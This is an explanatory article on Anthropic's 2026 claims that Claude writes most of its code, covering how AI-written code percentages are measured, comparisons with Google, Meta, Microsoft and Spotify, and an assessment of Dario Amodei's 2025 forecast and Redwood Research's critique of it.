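# Anthropic's February 2026 claim that Claude writes nearly all of its code

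## What Anthropic said in February 2026

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops Claude, a family of AI models that read and write text and code, and sells products that run on those models. On 3 February 2026, Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic's Labs team, said on stage that Claude was now writing "effectively 100%" of the code for most Anthropic products. Over the following days, some news outlets shortened this to the claim that AI writes all of Anthropic's code, or that Claude writes itself.

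The claim matters beyond Anthropic because programming employs millions of people, and other employers may follow a software company whose staff have stopped typing code. Programming is also a large part of building AI, so a model that does this work could speed up the development of its successor. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops the next one without human direction.

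The Claude-written share is the percentage of a specified body of code that Claude wrote. It doesn't measure how much code each engineer produces, how fast the company's models improve, or uplift, which is how many times more useful work a person does with AI than without it. An engineer who has Claude write all the code, then spends the time saved checking it, has a share of 100% and an uplift of about one.

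### The exchange at the Cisco AI Summit

Krieger was answering questions from Jeetu Patel, president and chief product officer of the network equipment maker Cisco. Cisco said more than 120 executives attended in person and over 18 million people watched the livestream. ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* quotes Krieger as saying that right now "for most products at Anthropic it's effectively 100% just Claude writing", and that the company had "created all the right scaffolds around it to let us trust it".

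Krieger's claim covers "most products", and he did not name the exceptions. "Effectively" allows for a few lines typed by people. "Writing" is only one part of making software, and Krieger did not say that Claude decides what to build or gives the final approval. He also did not give a method of counting.

Krieger's statement that "for most products it's 100%" does not establish Claude's share of the code across the whole company. If a company had ten products of equal size, and Claude wrote all the code for six and half the code for the other four, the statement would be true, but Claude's overall share would be 80%. Anthropic's real share may be much closer to 100%.

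Krieger used "scaffolds" to mean the checks around the code. ITPro described one in detail, in which Anthropic has set up Claude as an adversarial reviewer of proposed changes. Krieger said that when he submits work, Claude returns a list of security vulnerabilities and suggestions for restructuring the code, and he called it a "super tough grader". India Today's *Anthropic says AI writing nearly 100 percent code internally* (2026) reported Krieger saying that humans now do oversight and verification.

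In the same article, Krieger said that Anthropic routinely produces "2 to 3,000-line pull requests", particularly in the Labs team. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a codebase, and one this size would fill 40 to 60 printed pages at fifty lines a page. Checking that much code at once is a problem in itself. Labs builds experimental products. A new product has little existing code to break, so large additions are probably easier to accept there than in a mature system with millions of users.

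Much of the coverage got Krieger's job wrong. India Today called Krieger, who co-founded Instagram, Anthropic's chief product officer, but he had left that role three weeks before the summit, after about two years. Anthropic announced in *Introducing Labs* that he was joining Labs to build alongside Ben Mann, and that Ami Vora would lead the Product organisation. Field (2026), in *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator*, gave his new formal title as "member of technical staff", reporting to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Cisco's pages probably added to the confusion. Its session page, *Enterprise & AI*, billed Krieger as "Lead of Anthropic Labs" above a biography with the old title, and its *Newsroom post-event recap* used the old title again.

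The mistake is small, but it affects how to read the claim. A serving chief product officer would be describing teams he directed. In February, Krieger was working day to day with one small, fast team, and his statement covered products that other people now ran. He had overseen those products until mid-January, so he was still well placed to know how their engineers worked.

### How a change gets into the code

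A software product is built from a codebase, a shared collection of files, often millions of lines long, that many engineers change at the same time. Suppose Anthropic wants a button that saves a conversation to a file. An engineer makes a private copy of the code, writes the new lines and tries them out. The engineer then opens a pull request, which displays each added and deleted line. Automated tests check whether the change has broken anything. A reviewer reads the change, asks questions and may send it back. Once the reviewer approves, the engineer merges the change into the shared codebase. Later the company releases the new version to its customers.

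Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, handles the middle steps of this sequence. The engineer describes the button in ordinary language. Claude Code finds the files to change, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. It can then open the pull request. Programmers call such a system an agent because it takes many steps by itself to finish a task. The engineer has typed a few sentences of English and no code, so people would usually say Claude wrote 100% of the change.

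Krieger has described this way of working several times. In Every's *AI Makes Building Products Easy*, the transcript of a conversation about product design, he described sending tasks to Claude Code, turning to something else and returning to find the work finished. He admitted that his team in Labs had "way overbuilt" the first version of a product, because each extra option took only one pull request's worth of work. In a talk summarised in July 2026 by AI Engineer, a conference for programmers, Krieger recalled a colleague without technical training who asked him to change an internal product. He realised that he would ask Claude to do it, and wondered why the colleague needed to go through him.

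When engineers write code faster, work piles up at the later steps. At a large company, approved changes wait in a merge queue, which combines them in order so that two changes that work separately do not fail together. In the 2025 Lenny's Podcast episode *Mike Krieger*, Krieger said Anthropic had to completely redesign its merge queue because engineers were submitting so many more pull requests.

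### What "Claude is writing Claude" can mean

ITPro quoted Krieger as telling Patel that "Claude is now writing Claude". India Today quoted him at greater length, as saying that "Claude products and Claude code are being entirely written by Claude". These quotes were repeated more widely than the careful statement about most products, and they are much harder to interpret because people use the name Claude for several different things.

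One is the set of products around the model. The Claude phone app is ordinary software that draws the screen, stores conversations, handles payments and sends the user's words to the model. Claude Code is also one of these products, as is Claude Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who do not program. If Claude rewrote every line of the app, the app might improve, but the model's capabilities would not change.

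Another kind of code is the code that Anthropic's researchers use to train and test models. It includes programs that prepare training data, spread training across many thousands of chips, and measure how well the finished model performs. Customers never see this code, but improving it can make the next model better or cheaper, so this is the code that matters for judging whether AI is speeding up its own development.

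Finally, the model itself is a very large set of numbers called weights, which no human or AI writes line by line. In the first stage of training, a program has the model predict the next word in a piece of text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Later stages adjust the weights in a similar way to favour good answers and working code. Claude can influence the weights indirectly, by writing the training program or producing material for it, but it would be meaningless to say that Claude wrote 95% of them.

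Krieger's statement covers Anthropic's products. He said so explicitly in the version with "effectively 100%", and products had been his job for two years. The longer quotation is ambiguous because "Claude code", as India Today printed it, sounds the same as Claude Code, the programming tool. Krieger may have meant the tool, which is a product, or all the code related to Claude, which could include the training programs. The first reading fits his other remarks better, and none of the reported quotations mentions training or research. He did not claim on either reading that Claude sets its own weights or designs its successor.

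### The releases of 5 February

On 29 January, before Krieger gave his figure, Nolan (2026) had already reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that leading engineers at both companies, including Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had stopped writing code themselves. Krieger's conference remark probably became a larger story because of its timing. On 5 February, two days after the summit, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5.3-Codex.

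Both were strong programming models for their time. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page in the research group's database, confirms the date and ranks the model second of the 156 the group was tracking at its release. The Decoder noted that GPT-5.3-Codex was 12 percentage points ahead of Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well an agent operates a computer through typed commands. Neither is among the leading models now. In November, Dubach (2026) listed Opus 4.6 as a legacy model that Anthropic may retire as early as February 2027.

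Krieger made his remark before Opus 4.6 was released, and he was describing a practice that had already taken hold. Some reports ran the two events together. India Today, for example, discussed the remark on 9 February alongside Opus 4.6 and its ability to build a C compiler, a demanding program that translates code into machine instructions. Anthropic's staff may have been using Opus 4.6 internally when Krieger spoke, but they must have formed most of their habits on earlier models, and the new release cannot explain a figure that Cherny and others were giving in January.

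OpenAI made a different kind of claim in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), calling the model "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". According to the announcement, researchers used early versions of the model to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns over the course of training, and build applications that showed how its behaviour differed from that of earlier models. Engineers used it to improve the harness, the software that connects the model to the computer it works on, and to find out why the system so seldom reused earlier computations. During the launch, it adjusted the number of chips in service as traffic rose and fell.

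This is work on training and running a model, which Krieger did not mention. OpenAI did not say what share of the code its model had written. In each of OpenAI's examples, an employee used the model to work on a particular problem, so the account describes a capable assistant helping to develop a model, which falls well short of recursive self-improvement.

There is also little evidence of how much the assistance helped. OpenAI wrote of a "powerful acceleration" of its teams but gave no figure. In one example, a researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex was getting done per turn. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, pleased and displeased replies, and signs of progress. It ran them over the session logs and reported that users were happier and that it was making more progress per turn. Such a check is reasonable for a quick impression,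 but it is weak evidence of productivity because the model under study designed the measurement and a pleased reply doesn't show that the work was finished.

### How the press joined the stories

Writers began linking OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims on the day of the releases. Werth, in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that helped build itself*, asked whether AI was becoming self-improving. He mentioned OpenAI's statement alongside the release of Opus 4.6 and added that Anthropic had said something similar about Cowork. On 13 February, Nolan (2026) went further in *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution*, writing that the models had reached "a recursive milestone". Her evidence was OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.3-Codex and Cherny's account of how his team at Anthropic built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code.

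These two examples are less alike than the articles suggest. OpenAI's staff used a model to help train and run that same model, while Anthropic's staff used a model to write an application, Cowork, which could have failed without making the next Claude any worse. The Cowork story is good evidence of fast product development. It is relevant to improving models only indirectly, for example if the same tools save researchers time, and Cherny's anecdote has no information about that.

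Some coverage dropped Krieger's qualification. ITPro kept "for most products", but India Today wrote that Anthropic was using AI to generate nearly 100% of its code. *AI now writes 100% of Anthropic's code* (Mahadik, 2026) reported on 12 February that employees were using the company's tools to generate 100% of code, omitting "nearly" as well. Nolan's article the next day gave lower figures. Anthropic had previously told her magazine, Fortune, that AI generated 70% to 90% of the company's code, and Cherny had put the share for Claude Code at about 90%.

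Later statements have raised some of the numbers and changed what they refer to. In June 2026 Cherny said at a Fortune conference (2026) that Claude Code was "100% written by Claude Code", and that he had not written a line by hand in about eight months. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison published an interview in which a member of Anthropic's staff said that Claude Tag, an agent that employees instruct through their chat channels, was landing 65% of pull requests. Willison asked whether this meant all of Anthropic or only the Claude Code team, but the figure was for product engineering. It also counted pull requests, whereas Krieger had spoken of code.

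## Code records: what a percentage of AI-written code measures

The percentage of a company's code written by AI can be very different for the same month depending on whether the company counts pull requests or lines of code. To calculate the percentage, the company also has to decide which code to include and how to tell the AI's lines from a person's, which is called attribution. Companies rarely publish these decisions, even though the decisions can change the result by tens of percentage points.

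### Choices behind the percentage

Programmers produce far more code than they keep. A researcher may have Claude write a short script that renames a thousand files, run it once and delete it. The code for a failed experiment may never leave one person's computer. Merged code is the easiest part to count, because the codebase keeps a record of every change. People probably use AI most freely for throwaway scripts, which nobody will have to maintain, so a count that includes them tends to give AI a larger share.

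Some counts start before the code is finished. Claude Code proposes edits, the engineer accepts or rejects them, and the tool counts the accepted lines. According to Swarmia's *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a help page for software that tracks the work of engineering teams, an engineer could accept 200 lines while creating a pull request of 10. Presumably Claude would have replaced most of the 200 along the way.

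The percentage also depends on the unit counted. Most companies talk about lines, but a line may hold a single bracket or a long formula. Counting characters avoids this problem, though it gives extra weight to long names and comments. In a count of pull requests, a one-word correction counts as much as a 3,000-line feature, and the company needs a rule for pull requests that mix human and AI code. Anthropic's statistics for business customers of Claude Code count a pull request as made with the tool if at least one line came from the tool, so a team could score 100% while typing most of its code by hand.

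Anthropic has also published the rules for attributing lines to Claude Code in these customer statistics. When a team merges a pull request, the software extracts the added lines and looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after. It compares the added lines with what Claude Code wrote in those sessions, ignoring differences in capitalization, spacing and quotation marks. Lines of three characters or fewer don't count. Code that a developer has since changed by more than 20% isn't attributed to Claude Code.

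Anthropic calls the results deliberately conservative, and the rules do mostly lead to undercounting. If a feature takes six weeks to finish, the software ignores the sessions from the first three. Code that an engineer copies from an ordinary chat with Claude isn't counted either, because there is no Claude Code session to match it to. The software can also overcount, for example when a developer types a common line that Claude also wrote in the same file, but this should happen less often.

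Attribution also can't show who did the thinking. Claude gets credit for all 200 lines it writes from an engineer's detailed design, while an engineer who types a one-line repair gets credit for it even if Claude spent two hours finding the fault.

Codebases also contain files that neither a person nor an AI wrote. A lock file, for instance, lists the exact version of every outside package a program uses, and a single command can rewrite thousands of its lines. Anthropic's customer statistics exclude lock files and other auto-generated code. A company that includes them in its total will report a lower AI share, even if its engineers no longer write code by hand.

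Finally, a percentage of AI-written code may describe one person, a team or a whole company. The 100% figure that Nolan reported in January was for Cherny's code alone. In autumn 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, then added that this was true of "many teams" but not uniformly.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, disputed the claim. It estimated from public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. If the count included any code that was at all useful, such as scripts run once, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. These numbers are rough because Redwood Research did not have Anthropic's records, but they suggest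 that the broader definition could nearly double the share without any change in how people worked.

### One pull request, five percentages

Suppose an engineer merges a pull request of 1,000 lines. Claude wrote 900 of them, the engineer typed 50, and a program generated the other 50. While working on the change, Claude also wrote 2,000 lines of test scripts that the engineer never merged.

| What the company counts | Calculation | Claude's share |
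|---|---|---|
| All merged lines | 900 ÷ 1,000 | 90% |
| Merged lines without auto-generated ones | 900 ÷ 950 | about 95% |
| Merged lines and unmerged scripts | 2,900 ÷ 3,000 | about 97% |
| Merged lines, if attribution misses 300 of Claude's | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |
| Pull requests with at least one line from Claude | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% |

The engineer typed 50 lines in every case. In the 60% case, those lines are 5% of the pull request, but a reader would naturally assume that a person wrote 40%. The lines that attribution misses remain in the total, so they look like human work.

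Scripts can dominate the percentage. If Claude had written 20,000 lines of scripts instead of 2,000, its share of merged lines and scripts combined would be above 99%, even though the merged code would be the same. Light editing can also lower the share. Suppose the engineer renames a variable with one search-and-replace command, which changes a quarter of each of 100 lines Claude wrote. If the company applied a 20% limit on edits to each line, those 100 lines would no longer count as Claude's, and its share of merged lines would fall from 90% to 80%.

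### Anthropic's share in May 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic published a company-wide figure and defined what it measured. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, according to *When AI builds itself*, a report from the in-house Anthropic Institute. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview.

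The early figure may be a little too low. Before coding agents, engineers asked a chatbot for short pieces of code and pasted them into their editors, which made the code hard to trace. Anthropic did not describe how it measured the share in that period. Even if the true figure had been 10%, the share would still have risen to more than 80% in about fifteen months.

Anthropic's leaders had been giving higher numbers. TechSpot reported that Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, put the share at "90%-plus" on a podcast. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It also calls the 80% more conservative because gaps in attribution leave some of Claude's lines uncredited, and because the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated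 code and other material that no person typed.

These are the same adjustments as in the example above, and with them both numbers could be right. Anthropic did not say how large each adjustment is, so an outsider cannot calculate the 90% from the 80%. The 80% also comes from the company's records, while the 90% is what its leaders have "publicly estimated".

Anthropic has not said whether it applies the rules for its customer statistics to its own code. The two calculations seem to differ at least in how they treat auto-generated code. The customer statistics remove auto-generated files before calculating a share, but the footnote lists auto-generated code among the lines in Anthropic's own total. Removing all of that code would raise Claude's share.

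News outlets chose different numbers from the same report. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, uses the leaders' broader estimate, while The Next Web's, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, uses the share of merged lines.

The 80% figure is consistent with Krieger's February statement about most products but doesn't confirm it, because the figure covers everything the company merges and Anthropic did not publish separate shares for each product. Even a product whose engineers type no code would have a measured share below 100%, because the attribution system is imperfect and includes auto-generated files.

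### The figures from autumn 2026

Anthropic published newer numbers when it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 27 October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on the company's securities filing, put the proportion of code written by Claude at 90%. A week later, Linford's *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (2026) reported from the amended filing that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's new code. These figures deserve more trust than a remark on a podcast because investors can sue a company over false statements in its securities filings.

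It is unclear whether Claude's share has risen since May. If "new code" means merged lines, the share rose from more than 80% to more than 90% in about half a year, which would fit the earlier trend. If the term also includes scripts and experiments, Anthropic's leaders were already giving the same figure in the spring.

The figures for the Claude Code team also seem to conflict. Cherny's figure in June was 100%, but in October InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) put Claude's share of the team's code at roughly 90%. The programmers are unlikely to have resumed writing a tenth of their code by hand between June and October. Cherny was more likely describing how the team works, and the 90% may come from a count that includes auto-generated files or misses some of Claude's lines.

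### Eight times as much code per engineer

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work for longer without help.

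The report is inconsistent about the baseline. Its introduction compares today's engineers with those of 2021 to 2025, while the main text uses 2024. Output was already rising in 2025, so including that year would raise the baseline and make an eightfold increase more impressive. Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses 2021 to 2024 as the baseline (Kwa 2026). This is probably what Anthropic meant, and it fits the main text because output hardly changed in those four years.

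The introduction also says that engineers ship eight times as much "on average", while the main text refers to "the typical engineer", which could be quite different. Suppose nine engineers each merge four times as much code as before, and a tenth, who runs dozens of agents at once, merges 44 times as much. The average increase is eightfold, but the typical engineer's is fourfold. If Anthropic used the simplest method and divided all merged lines by the number of engineers, the eightfold figure is an average, and a few heavy users may account for much of it.

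Some of the additional code is work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and repairs that teams had put off for years. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic says it does not reward employees for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the count. It also says that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The figure does not measure how much useful work the additional code represents.

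Code volume has also been growing outside Anthropic. GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, received about one billion commits (saved batches of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. A commit can be any size, so this growth is not directly comparable with Anthropic's eightfold rise in lines of code, but it makes a large rise at Anthropic easier to believe.

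### Combining the share and the increase

In the second quarter of 2026, an engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the 20% not attributed to Claude would be 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024.

This is odd at first sight. Many of Anthropic's engineers say they have stopped typing code, so the remainder ought to have shrunk.

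Part of the answer is that 80% is a minimum. If Claude's share is *s*, the remainder is 8 × (1 − *s*) units. At a share of 87.5%, the remainder equals the 2024 output, and at 90% it is 0.8 units. A few percentage points above 80% therefore make a large difference to the conclusion.

The remainder also includes code that people didn't type. Auto-generated files tend to grow with the codebase, because each new package or service adds some. If they made up 10% of merged lines in both periods, they would have grown from 0.1 units to 0.8. Suppose also that attribution now misses Claude's work on another 8% of merged lines, or 0.64 units. People would then have typed 0.16 of the remaining 1.6 units, less than a fifth of what they typed in 2024.

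With these assumptions, people type 2% of merged lines, and Claude writes about 98% of the code that isn't auto-generated. Anthropic has not published the quantities needed to check this. The 10% and 8% are invented, only to show that a measured share of 80%, an eightfold increase and engineers hardly typing any code can all be true at once. Some teams may still write a good deal of code by hand.

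Claude's part of the calculation depends less on such assumptions. If "low single digits" means 3%, Claude wrote about 0.03 units per engineer per day in 2024 and at least 6.4 in 2026, roughly 200 times as much. Almost all of the increase in merged code is therefore code that Anthropic attributes to Claude.

This arithmetic has limits. The share is for May, while the eightfold figure is for a quarter that had not ended when Anthropic published it. The share covers all merged lines, but the increase may describe a typical engineer. If the average engineer merged six times as much code instead of eight, the remainder would be at most 1.2 units. Employees who are not engineers can also merge code with Claude's help, and Anthropic did not say whether either figure includes their lines. The remainder also does not measure what engineers would produce without Claude, since they now spend their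 time differently.

### How Google, Microsoft and Spotify count

Google's latest figure, 75% of new code, looks close to Anthropic's. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported in April that the share had been 25% in 2024 and 50% the previous autumn. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, gave about 30% for 2025, which may refer to a month before that autumn. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the 75% is AI-generated and approved by engineers. This suggests that Google counts reviewed code and leaves out throwaway scripts, so what its figure measures is probably closer to Anthropic's 80% than to the leaders' 90%.

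Pichai did not give a unit or say how AI code is counted after an engineer edits it. In 2024, Google's researchers described a measure that divided the number of characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones programmers typed. The result was about 50%, twice the share Pichai gave for the same year. Google may have changed its method since then, so even its own figures of 25%, 50% and 75% may not all measure the same thing.

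Meta's target for 2026 was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. This target is weaker than Google's level, though Semafor described the two as similar. Meta could meet it with AI writing just under half of its code if all engineers wrote the same amount and the other 35% did not use AI.

The best-known figure for Microsoft is much older. In April 2025, Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said that software had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories, at least for some projects. Repositories store whole codebases, so taken literally, he was describing all of Microsoft's code, not only the new code. If a company has 10 million lines that people wrote and adds a million more, 75% of them written by AI, then AI has written only about 7% of the total. Nadella was answering a question on stage and may simply have meant recent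 code. "Written by software" could also include auto-generated files. His figure is too old and too imprecise to rank Microsoft against Google or Anthropic.

Spotify counts pull requests. Niklas Gustavsson, Spotify's chief architect, said in an interview with Cherny for Anthropic's *Office Hours* that the company attributes 73% of its pull requests to AI, and that AI tools had raised the frequency of pull requests by more than 75%. Spotify has 2,900 engineers, so these figures describe a large organisation rather than one enthusiastic team.

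The unit is especially important at Spotify, which divides its code into thousands of components and may have to make the same small change in every one when it replaces an outdated package. For years it made these changes with conventional scripts, which produced millions of pull requests without any AI. It later built an agent called Honk, now based on Claude, for changes too complicated for scripts. One decision to update a package can therefore lead to thousands of AI-authored pull requests of a few lines each. Gustavsson did not say how much of the 73% is maintenance of this kind, or how Spotify classifies pull requests from the older scripts.

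Spotify's two numbers can be combined in the same way as Anthropic's. If Spotify merged 100 pull requests a day before AI, it now merges 175. AI accounts for 73% of them, or about 128, and the other 47 are less than half the original number. But at Anthropic, the code not attributed to Claude may have grown. The two companies' engineers may still work in much the same way, because the companies count differently. Spotify credits AI with everything in a pull request it classifies as AI-authored, including auto-generated files and any lines that a person typed, while Anthropic counts lines and doesn't attribute that material to Claude.

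## Amodei's 2025 forecast checked against dated statements

Krieger made his remark almost eleven months after Dario Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. Whether the forecast came true depends on whose code Amodei meant, because the evidence for Anthropic is very different from that for the rest of the software industry.

### The wording of the forecast

Amodei made the forecast on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank. Its president, Mike Froman, had asked whether AI would let people do more or leave them without work. Amodei used programming as his example because AI was advancing fastest there. According to the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was not far off, and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six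 months". He said AI "may" be writing practically all of it within a year.

He then said that programmers would still specify what the software is for, make the main design decisions, fit new code to existing code, and judge whether a design is secure. An engineer who describes a feature in English and lets Claude write it is therefore doing what Amodei predicted.

Counting from 10 March 2025, Amodei's forecast of 90% was due to come true between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and his forecast of "essentially all" by 10 March 2026.

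Amodei did not say whose code he meant, but he probably meant all software. Froman had asked about employment in general, and "the world" is an odd way to describe one company. Still, Amodei introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's experience with its own engineers. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all software, reporting three days later that AI would write "90% of all the code produced". The magazine's photo caption said AI would write all code within a year, omitting his "may", although the article quoted his sentence correctly.

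He also did not say whether throwaway scripts counted or what unit he was using. In February 2026 he recalled having predicted 90% of "the lines of code", so he probably meant lines.

One part of the forecast is firmer than the other. "I think we'll be there" expresses a fairly confident expectation, but "may" could mean a probability of 20% or 70%, and no single outcome could prove it wrong. Amodei gave no probability for his predictions about code, although earlier in the conversation he said he was 70% or 80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years.

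### What Anthropic's staff said, and when

Anthropic does not seem to have published a defined, company-wide figure for Claude's share of its code until June 2026, so the evidence for both deadlines comes mostly from staff interviews and posts. Krieger spoke first, in *Anthropic's CPO on what comes next* (Lenny's Podcast, 2025), released five days before the three-month mark. On 27 December, Willison (2025) reprinted one of Cherny's posts on his website. Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), both long podcast interviews, followed in early 2026.

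| Date | Speaker | Wording | Scope | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2025 | Krieger, on Lenny's Podcast | "Over half", "probably over 70%" | Anthropic | Pull requests generated with Claude Code |
| 5 June 2025 | Krieger, on Lenny's Podcast | "95% plus" | Claude Code | Code; he called it a guess |
| September 2025 | Amodei, quoted by Redwood Research | "70, 80, 90%" | Anthropic | Code, undefined |
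| October 2025 | Amodei, quoted by Redwood Research | "absolutely true", then "on many teams" | Anthropic and some customers | Code, undefined |
| 27 December 2025 | Cherny, quoted by Willison | "Every single line" | Cherny's own work over thirty days | Merged lines |
| January 2026 | Cherny, quoted by Nolan | "pretty much 100%" | Anthropic | Code, undefined |
| 29 January 2026 | A spokesperson, cited by Nolan | Between 70% and 90% | Anthropic | Code, undefined |
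| 3 February 2026 | Krieger, at the Cisco summit | "effectively 100%" | Most products | Code, undefined |
| 13 February 2026 | Amodei, to Patel | "That happened, at least at some places" | Anthropic and some customers | Lines of code |
| 4 March 2026 | Cherny, to The Pragmatic Engineer | "something like 80%" | Anthropic, on average | Code, undefined |

The June 2025 podcast episode also opens with a figure of 90% for the whole company, which the host, Lenny Rachitsky, attributed to an engineering lead at Anthropic. Krieger's own company-wide numbers were lower and counted pull requests, so his 70% of pull requests could easily have been only half of the lines of code.

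Cherny's December post is the most precise of these statements. In thirty days he merged 259 pull requests, or nearly nine a day, containing 497 commits. They added 40,000 lines, about 150 per pull request, and removed 38,000. In the March interview he said he had switched as soon as he started using Claude Opus 4.5, shortly before its November release. About a month later he noticed that he had stopped opening his code editor, and uninstalled it. But Cherny created Claude Code, and few people had more reason to work this way, so his record shows what was possible at the end of 2025 and very little about the average engineer.

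In January he said Claude wrote "pretty much 100%" of the whole company's code, but in March he said about 80%. Anthropic's engineers had surely not started writing more code by hand in between. The January figure was probably his impression of how his colleagues worked, while the March figure, which is close to what Anthropic later measured, may have come from internal records. In the March interview he used "pretty much 100%" for the proportion of technical employees who use Claude Code every day. Someone who sees every colleague using the tool could easily overestimate how much of the code it writes.

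Most of the figures near 100% describe one person, one team or a set of products, and most of the company-wide figures are between 70% and 90%. Amodei said "70, 80, 90%" in September 2025, and the spokesperson gave the same range four months later, although Anthropic's models had improved considerably in between and staff such as Cherny had stopped typing code themselves. Either Amodei's range was too high in September, or he and the spokesperson were counting different things.

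### Redwood Research's verdict

In October 2025, at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, Amodei told the company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that some people thought his prediction was wrong, but that within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with, "that is absolutely true". Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei said this was true "on many teams", though "not uniformly". News outlets mostly reported the first answer. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025), for example, opened by reporting that the forecast had become reality.

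Redwood Research examined the claim that month, a little over seven months after the forecast. It took the forecast to be about Anthropic alone, the reading most favourable to Amodei, and said the forecast would look "substantially worse" if it covered all professional software engineering. It counted the kind of code that employees write or might have written, probably measured by what they merge, and left out code that models produce during their own training. It also counted extra code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, which again favoured Amodei.

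Even so, Redwood concluded that the prediction had failed, because it estimated that Claude wrote only about 50% of merged lines across Anthropic. An Anthropic employee had claimed at a conference that the company-wide figure was 90%, but Redwood called this "straightforwardly false" after private conversations with other employees.

Redwood also estimated how wrong Amodei had been. It took his window of three to six months to imply a best guess of about four and a half months and a roughly 65% chance that AI would reach 90% within six months. It now expected Anthropic to need 9 to 15 months, putting the date between December 2025 and June 2026. Redwood had predicted that Amodei would be wrong, and it guessed that its own probabilities would have beaten his by "a little over 1 bit". A one-bit advantage means giving twice the probability to what actually happened. If Amodei left a 35% chance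 of missing the six-month deadline, Redwood's figure would have been somewhat above 70%. By this measure, the forecast was a moderate error that a reasonable forecaster will sometimes make.

The post was more concerned about Amodei's failure to admit the mistake than about the aggressive forecast. He had later called the prediction "absolutely true", qualified this only when Benioff pressed him, and never clearly corrected the record. Redwood did not blame the journalists. It advised readers to put little trust in Amodei's unprepared remarks, even on simple questions such as how much code AI writes at his company, especially when he has an incentive to make AI progress look fast. Anthropic also expected powerful AI by early 2027, and its plans for reducing the dangers of AI depend on people believing what it says about them. Krieger recalled on Lenny's Podcast that Amodei had complained about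 people laughing at his predictions before they came true, but had conceded that some would fail.

Redwood defended Amodei on other points. It noted that people often misquote him, and that he had said AI "may" be writing essentially all code within a year, which is weaker than saying he expected it. It also praised him for making predictions at all, and worried that its criticism would discourage executives from doing so. It asked Anthropic for more forecasts covering the next 3 to 12 months, with clear criteria for success. It suggested forecasting something more useful than the share of code, such as which engineering tasks AI will be able to do alone.

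One of its doubts about the share was that Anthropic's staff may use Claude partly to test their own product. Cherny's account of his first weeks at the company in 2024 supports this. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that a colleague rejected his first pull request because he had written it by hand, and directed him to an early internal tool that took him half a day to learn. Employees encouraged in this way will have AI write code even when typing it themselves would be quicker.

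Redwood's 50% is a rough estimate based on conversations that outsiders cannot check. It is still much more believable than 90%, because Anthropic later measured the share at more than 80% in May 2026, after a long rise. If the true share had already been 90% in October 2025, measured the same way, it would probably have had to fall during the months when the models were improving most.

### How Anthropic answered

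Anthropic does not appear to have replied to Redwood directly. The spokesperson's January range of 70% to 90% was already a weaker claim than "absolutely true", though the company did not present it as a correction.

Amodei defended the forecast in the February interview with Patel. Patel had objected that the number of lines AI writes is a poor guide to productivity, since compilers have long produced the machine code that computers run and nobody calls programming automated because of it. Amodei agreed, calling 90% of lines "a very weak criterion", and said people had wrongly heard him predict that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He described later stages in which AI writes all the code, then does 90% of an engineer's present tasks, then does all of them, and finally demand for engineers falls.

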